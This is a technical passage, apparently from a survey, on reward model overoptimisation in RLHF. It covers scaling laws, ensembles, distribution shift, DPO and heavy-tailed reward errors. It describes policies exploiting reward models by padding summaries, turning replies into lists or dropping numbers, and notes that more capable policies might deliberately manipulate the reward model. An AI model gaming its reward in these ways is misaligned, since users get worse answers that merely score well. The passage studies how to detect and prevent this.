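The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values in the two laws. Dividing each law by $d$ gives the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-n, this average starts at $\alpha$ and drops by $\beta$ with each further unit. For reinforcement learning, it is $\alpha$ at $d=1$ and drops by $\beta$ each time the distance grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

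The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats with a score of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at 25 nats. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so its peak is even more sensitive to $\beta$.

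Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted gold scores well up to $n=60{,}000$. The law for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well from early to later in a run, but it cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope fitted the data worse, extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient. Gao and colleagues based both laws on data and did not derive them from a theory of how reward models fail.

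### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the models grew. These patterns made the peak gold score predictable from the reward model's size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from size for reward models that give their judgement as text, even when the reward model is larger than the policy.

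More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not vary with the number of comparisons in a simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their sizes and amounts of data, but they found only weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model trained a policy. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on fixed test data than those that did not, but they usually did worse once a policy was optimising the reward.

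Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned reward and gold score. This is some evidence that more capable policies do not exploit a reward model faster, but it comes from only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

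Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to the policy, such as a shift in phrasing, may add to the divergence without affecting either reward. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against learned reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

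Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would have done. It did raise the learned reward at a given divergence, which only widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. (Later work has proved when a KL penalty can and cannot prevent a collapse.)

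### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Some of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, $\hat r=r+\varepsilon$, where both parts have a normal distribution with mean zero. Selecting responses with a high $\hat r$ favours those with a high true reward, but also those with a lucky error. On average,

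$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r=c]=c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, exactly half of the apparent gain is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each part, best-of-n gives the following averages:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
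| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The learned reward is always twice the true reward, but the true reward never falls. More noise would make the true reward rise more slowly, but still never fall. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for small bounded errors. Since their gold scores do fall, either the errors have another distribution, such as one with heavier tails, or they depend on the response in a way this model leaves out.

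Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute the fall to responses leaving the learning distribution. In their example, the labelled answers have 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are better. A reward model may learn that longer is always better and give the highest reward to 1,000-word answers, even if readers stop wanting more detail after 300. Optimisation then improves answers until they reach 300 words and makes them worse as they grow longer.

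They interpret the coefficients the same way. Noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the learned reward from the start, which affects $\alpha$, while the distribution shift would account for most of $\beta$. This is an interpretation, because the experiments did not measure how the reward model's accuracy changed as the policy moved, or vary the shift while holding everything else fixed.

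*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward can also have a large error close to the starting distribution, and that optimisation can exploit this error by making the affected outputs more frequent. The bad output in the one-in-a-thousand example is such a case, because the starting policy already produces it occasionally.

### Tests of the shift explanation

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the reward model's accuracy on responses inside and outside its training data. They trained a second model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training responses. A response counts as unsupported if it contains any token to which this second model assigns effectively zero probability, given the preceding text. They collected responses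 from throughout policy training and compared each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt.

For supported responses, the learned reward agreed with the gold model about which of the two was better 75.91% of the time, roughly as often as on ordinary test data. For unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued. The shift explanation predicts this pattern, although other differences could contribute. For example, a long response has more chances to contain an unsupported token, and the reward model might be worse at judging long responses anyway.

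Dai and colleagues also changed the training algorithm so that unsupported tokens received the lowest possible value, while supported tokens kept their usual values. With learned reward models of three sizes, the gold score then kept rising throughout training, whereas it fell in most runs with other methods. It also kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already started to get worse. This is the best evidence that much of the fall happens because the policy leaves the data, and that KL divergence is a crude measure of whether it has.

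Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct the reward model instead. They paused policy training, refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, and continued. In the refitting, each pair of responses has the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)},$$

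where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the starting one. This is the same change of measure as in the regret bound. It makes the reward model more accurate on responses that the current policy favours, at the expense of others, and requires no new labels.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% of the time with Ackermann and colleagues' method. However, their method also moved the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy at each pause, so refitting the reward model may not explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%, and moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Refitting the reward model once as well gave 68.6%, and refitting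 it twice gave 71.7%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the change to the penalty. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. Their results are consistent with the shift explanation but do little to confirm it.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that whether the true reward fell depended on where the labels came from. With human labels, the policies' win rate rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. The same happened with simulated annotators whose labels included random errors. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent, the win rate did not fall, even for the best of 1,024 responses. A single label disagreed with the majority of three about 35% of the time for humans, 43% for the noisy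 simulation and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Random errors alone seemed to be enough to cause the fall.

The policies moved away from their data in all three cases, so the shift alone was not enough to cause a fall over the range tested. But noisy labels are not necessary for a fall, since Gao and colleagues saw one with perfectly consistent labels. Noisy labels plausibly increase the error that the coverage ratio multiplies in the regret bound.

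This is consistent with the argument about independent noise. A network fitted to noisy labels tends to make similar errors on similar responses, so a policy can move towards a group of responses that the network overrates. The errors in the table above are independent across responses, so there is no such group.

### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the starting policy, the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

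$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the number of labels and the KL budget, which caps how far the policy can move, sets the limit, so increasing only the other does not help.

Their theory treats the task as choosing from a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. They prove that no policy can gain more than

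$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality between two distributions, which bounds the gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy can raise its average reward only by shifting probability towards the upper tail, where a normal distribution has so little probability that each further step requires more divergence.

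$M$ limits the gain because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one yields an average gain of zero. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ labelled responses, and the expected maximum of $N$ independent normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

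To show that the limits are nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once. These comparisons give a complete ranking. A policy that draws a random subset and picks its highest-ranked member then achieves a gain of the same order as the upper bound. Random label errors change the law's constants but not its form.

The law levels off instead of falling because it describes the best that any policy could do with the available labels. A policy that follows a flawed reward past the point where the law levels off can do worse. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\log(pM)$. In practice nobody knows $p$. Even if $p$ is assumed to be 1, for 300,000 comparisons the upper bound puts the limit on useful divergence at 13.3 nats and the lower bound puts it at 6.7.

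To test the dependence on $M$, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy produced 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each learned reward, they applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

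For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The sharp slowdown in gains is therefore well established, but its exact form is less certain. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels for this model contained random errors. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger reward models.

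If the gain is strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 11%. Doubling the gain available from 300,000 comparisons would take about $8\times10^{21}$ of them. Tenfold more labels also justify only 2.3 more nats of divergence, which in best-of-n means drawing ten times as many samples. (The fitted lines include a constant, so the percentages in the experiment can differ.)

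The proof assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen in advance, independently of the rewards, so these figures do not cover repeated rounds of labelling on a policy's improved outputs. The experiment only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, without human labels or policy training. The law fitted well even though the gold scores for individual prompts were not exactly normally distributed.

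### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses the formula for the best penalised policy in reverse, so that every policy implies a reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting this implied reward to the comparisons therefore trains the policy in a single step.

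In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights for each. GPT-4 judged how often the policies' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

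As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. Discouraging long answers did not remove the problem. The implied reward's accuracy in predicting preferences was also a poor guide to the policy's win rate.

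Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well. The data confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they are not enough to distinguish between the two laws.

There is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit here, so the explanation must differ somewhat. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, so a policy can minimise it by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and C 98%. In a small simulated task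 with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the sequences in the data fell.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the data convincingly explained why methods that learn only from fixed data do worse than methods that sample from the current policy. The paper hypothesises that fixed data regularise the policy badly because they are not sampled from the policy as it changes during training. It therefore reweights the data by importance sampling, as Ackermann and colleagues do for reward models.

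## Twenty-five reward models that agree on test data and disagree after optimisation

When a method such as DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, the data leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. A separate reward model has the same problem, because many different reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well and the random seed helps determine which one a run produces. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect by training the same kind of reward model 25 times.

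They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, from scratch with five random seeds. The seed set the initial weights and the sample of text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labelled data, again changing only the seed. They repeated all this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. (For the news task, the reward models learned to judge whether one text follows from another, instead of learning from preferences.)

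The table gives the average accuracy on held-out data in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| Assistant replies | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.6 |
| News summaries | 86.7 ± 0.9 | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

A developer choosing among 25 models of one size would have had almost nothing to go on.

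### Same accuracy, different choices

The models differed much more once Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select responses. With best-of-16, two of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the same Reddit summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, but only 40% of the time if they did not. For assistant replies the figures were 55% and 44%. Models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time at every size. (Picking at random would give 6% agreement.)

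Each model also scored its own selections higher than the other models did. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 0.67 to 2.88 under the model that made the selection, to 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and to 2.35 under the rest. The gain under this last group was 76% of the gain under the selecting model. The share was also 76% with best-of-2, so disagreement reduced the gain by a constant proportion, much as independent noise would. The real share may have been smaller, since models trained on the same data can share errors.

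Reinforcement learning moves the policy further. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each test post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially with a small KL penalty, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Part of the drop may instead come from the policy's responses becoming more alike during training, which would make them harder to rank consistently.

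Eisenstein and colleagues describe the reward models as underspecified because the data determine how a model behaves on the learning distribution but not elsewhere. Suppose that longer summaries in the labelled data always contain more facts. A reward model that favours length and one that favours facts then make the same predictions on held-out pairs, and collecting more such pairs cannot distinguish them. A policy trained on the first model can increase its reward by padding its summaries, but the second model would not reward the padding.

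Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start with the same internal features, which probably explains why they extrapolate more similarly. Models with equal accuracy can also make different errors. Two that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could in principle disagree on up to 57% of them, so some of the differences may exist before any optimisation.

### Averaging the models

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and tried several ways to combine their scores. If one model scores a response at 3 and the other four score it at 0, the mean is 0.6 and the median and minimum are both 0. The mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the models, is −0.6.

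The median and the minimum require the reward models to share a zero point, for the same reason that worst-case planning does in inverse reward design. Eisenstein and colleagues set one by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero.

The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, using the 3-billion-parameter models and the mean. A larger T5 reward model served as the evaluator.

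| Task | One reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best-of-32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The choice of rule made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

Ensembles made a bigger difference in reinforcement learning with weak reward models. The next table gives the evaluator's average score for assistant policies trained against the smallest models, again using the mean.

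| Penalty weight λ | One reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds reached a higher peak score at a smaller penalty, and their score then fell much more gently. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the score of these ensembles did not fall over the range tested.

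The evaluator was trained on the same data as the models it was used to check, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these preferences, to compare responses. These comparisons confirmed that ensembles helped, but they also showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

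### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the labelled data. They found five, and ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds prevented none of them.

On the assistant task, about half of the replies became lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Lists made up only about 8% of the labelled replies and were equally common among preferred and rejected ones. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more. News summaries instead became very short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting an article.

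The ensemble members learned similar trends from the same data and extended them in the same direction, so their errors do not average out as the unrelated errors in the two-room grid do. If every model learns that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, the average still favours a summary twice as long as any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but are overconfident far from the training data.

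A better measure of disagreement would not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot identify an error common to all the models. Each score is the true quality plus that model's error, so adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. If five models all give a padded summary a 2, its true quality could be 2 with no errors, or 0 with a shared error of 2. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or new human labels.

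For $J$ models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

Here $D$ is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, assuming all the models share any constant offset for a prompt. As the correlation rises, the ensemble becomes less reliable while its members appear to agree more. Adding models lowers the variance towards $\rho\sigma^2$ but not below it.

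Afrin and Shihab express this as the number of independent models that would be equally reliable, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. They estimated this number at about 1.5 for panels of four real reward models. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be only as reliable as 1.8 independent models. The estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model enters every estimated error and looks like a shared mistake.

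They also tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. With best-of-32, averaging all five instead of using one raised the share of correct selections from about 7% to 10%. No other way of combining them was clearly better than the mean. The policy solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit when an ensemble supplies the reward for policy training. Using several evaluator models made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy on GSM8K improved at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

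### What a larger ensemble converges to

Suppose each training run produces a reward model drawn independently from a distribution with mean $\bar r$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the rewards are bounded, the true reward of the best penalised policy for an ensemble of $n$ models converges to that of the best penalised policy for $\bar r$, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. A large enough ensemble is therefore as good as having the true reward if $\bar r$ equals it, but adding models does not remove any bias in $\bar r$.

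Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the bound on the loss from random differences between them but does not change the bias. A developer cannot use the bound to decide how many models are enough, because its constant can be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$ for rewards between $-M$ and $M$. With $M=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is about 5 billion.

Averaging out independent errors can matter so much because the best penalised policy depends exponentially on the reward. An error $e$ in the learned reward multiplies an output's probability by $\exp(e/\lambda)$, before rescaling, compared with the policy that the true reward would produce. Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and one reward model overrates a bad output by 1. Training on that model alone multiplies the output's probability by about 22,000. If four other models score the output correctly, the average error is 0.2 and the factor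 is only 7.4. If all five make the same mistake, the factor is still about 22,000.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Some shared errors occur on responses unlike those in the training data. A measure of unfamiliarity can detect these responses even if every reward model rates them highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses such a measure in best-of-n selection with a single reward model.

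Their method, called caution, trains a second network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for a response. The training responses come from the policy itself and need no labels. The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and larger for unusual ones, so the method selects the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y)-c\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

$T$ gives the reward model's features, $P$ gives the predicted ones, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding a program for reaching states where its predictions fail.

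Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then also applied it to MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$, then at $n=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
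| Familiarity only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and also raised the peak. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model, so it served more as a substitute for the reward model's judgement than as a correction to it.

One example suggests that the penalty detects departures from the usual format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 responses, although its answer was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. A preference for the usual format is useful if answers in that format are more often right. But it could count against a correct solution that uses an unusual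 method, and it would do little to correct a reward model's error on familiar responses, such as a mild preference for lists.

The predictor's size and the features it predicts also matter. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses. Predicting the features of a random network worked much worse. At $n=512$, with the best penalty strength for each, predicting random features reached 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's features.

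Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified setting in which responses are vectors drawn from a normal distribution and both rewards are linear. The true reward depends only on a few familiar directions. The learned reward is correct in those directions but can be wrong in all others. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of its error divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-n obtains, on average, a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of the highest true reward among the $n$ responses. With $s=1$ this is 71%, however large $n$ is. With a suitable penalty, the average shortfall from the highest true reward stays below a constant. Since the highest true reward grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of it as $n$ increases.

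This result assumes that unfamiliar directions never contain anything good, which is the case most favourable to caution. It also doesn't reproduce the fall in true reward that the method is meant to prevent, because the errors behave like independent noise. The theory assumes the predictor is trained only on responses confined to the familiar directions, but the experiments trained it on ordinary samples from the policy.

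### Whether test scores predict the trained policy

The 25 reward models show that models with equal test scores can behave differently after optimisation. A related question is whether a reward model with a higher test score produces a better policy.

There is a theoretical reason for doubt. An ordinary test does not reflect the exponential reweighting in the best penalised policy, so *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* starts from a weighted error,

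$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\,(\hat r-r)^2\big].$$

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. These good responses count for 1% of an ordinary test, but for 60% of the weighted version with $\lambda=0.2$ and 99.6% with $\lambda=0.1$. A reward model that fails only on these responses can score well on the ordinary test and still lead to a poor policy.

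These weights depend on the true reward, so they give little importance to bad responses that the reward model overrates. The paper's bound on the loss in true reward accounts for these responses through a separate coverage factor. In practice nobody knows the true reward, so the paper also analyses weights taken from an existing reward model. The bound is looser with these weights, because an imperfect model can concentrate the weight on a narrow set of responses that it rates highly. The proofs apply to a simple setting in which inputs are normally distributed and the reward depends on a single hidden direction.

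In experiments, how well a test predicts a reward model's performance depends on how similar the test is to the model's eventual use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection, which is a very similar task.

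The scores were useful for choosing a reward model for policy training, but not sufficient. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if it was built from a different family of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply taking the top model on the benchmark.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, across several language models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from policy training. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement substantially better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* had explained why this might happen. Training uses the reward model only on the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, and a general benchmark may contain neither. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users'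 preferences predicted the quality of best-of-n selection and of trained policies better than other benchmarks did.

In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of robots trained with it. Its models rate a robot's progress on a task on a discrete scale. Progress on a task is narrower than the helpfulness of a reply, which may leave a policy less room to find behaviour that the model overrates.

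Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a test that uses the policy's own weighting without training a policy. Let $w=e^{\hat r/\lambda}/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\lambda}]$ be the factor by which the best penalised policy changes a response's probability. These factors average 1 under the reference policy, so the gain in true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r,w).$$

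A developer can sample responses from the reference policy, score them with each candidate reward model and with a trusted measure of quality, and choose the candidate with the highest covariance. In the experiments, estimates of the gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but they settled more slowly when $\lambda$ was small.

The test predicts the result of ideal optimisation, but the policies trained with standard algorithms fell well short of that. The test also depends on the sample. If a rare bad output is missing, a reward model that greatly overrates that output could still rank first.

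## Heavy-tailed reward errors under a KL penalty

A test can miss a rare output that the reward model badly overrates, so developers also rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy away from such outputs. The usual argument is that the learned reward is accurate near the reference policy and less accurate elsewhere. A policy that stays close should therefore improve before it reaches the serious errors.

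Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the labelled outputs generally do not come from the reference policy. In their own assistant task, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the labelled replies, while the reference policy was a small PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on the preferred ones. The fine-tuning brings the two distributions closer but does not make them equal. For a fixed prompt, the ratio that determines coverage has two factors:

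$$\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{D(y)}.$$

The KL penalty restrains only how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some reply 100 times as often as it appears in the labelled data, the coverage ratio is at least 100 before training starts, when the KL divergence is still zero.

### Large errors at almost no cost

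The penalty can fail even if the labels do come from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r=r+\varepsilon$, and show that the outcome depends on how often the reference policy produces very large errors. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

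$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0.$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Power laws, such as a tail probability of $1/t^2$, have heavy ones.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves any expected learned reward you like at a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct it, pick a threshold $t$ and let $q(t)$ be the reference policy's probability of exceeding it. Scale up all outputs above the threshold by the same factor, so that their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down the rest. This moves a probability of about $c/t$ by a distance of at least about $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$. The cost is

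$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}+\Big(1-\frac ct\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-q(t)}\;\le\;\frac ct\log\frac1{q(t)}$$

for large $t$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ equals $t$ and the cost stays near $c$.

The table shows the cost for $c=10$. The coverage ratio is for the power-law tail, with data drawn from the reference policy.

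| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t after the change | Coverage ratio | KL divergence, tail 1/t² | KL divergence, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The mean learned reward rises by at least about 10 in every row, and by about 20 with the power-law tail, because outputs above $t$ average $2t$. As the divergence falls towards zero, the coverage ratio grows without limit, so a small divergence is no evidence that the policy has stayed in the region the data covered.

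The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the penalty weight. The formula for the best penalised policy is also undefined, because its normalising constant, the average of $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ under the reference policy, is infinite. The result also holds for language models that choose one token at a time, because for any required distribution over whole responses, some token-by-token policy produces it.

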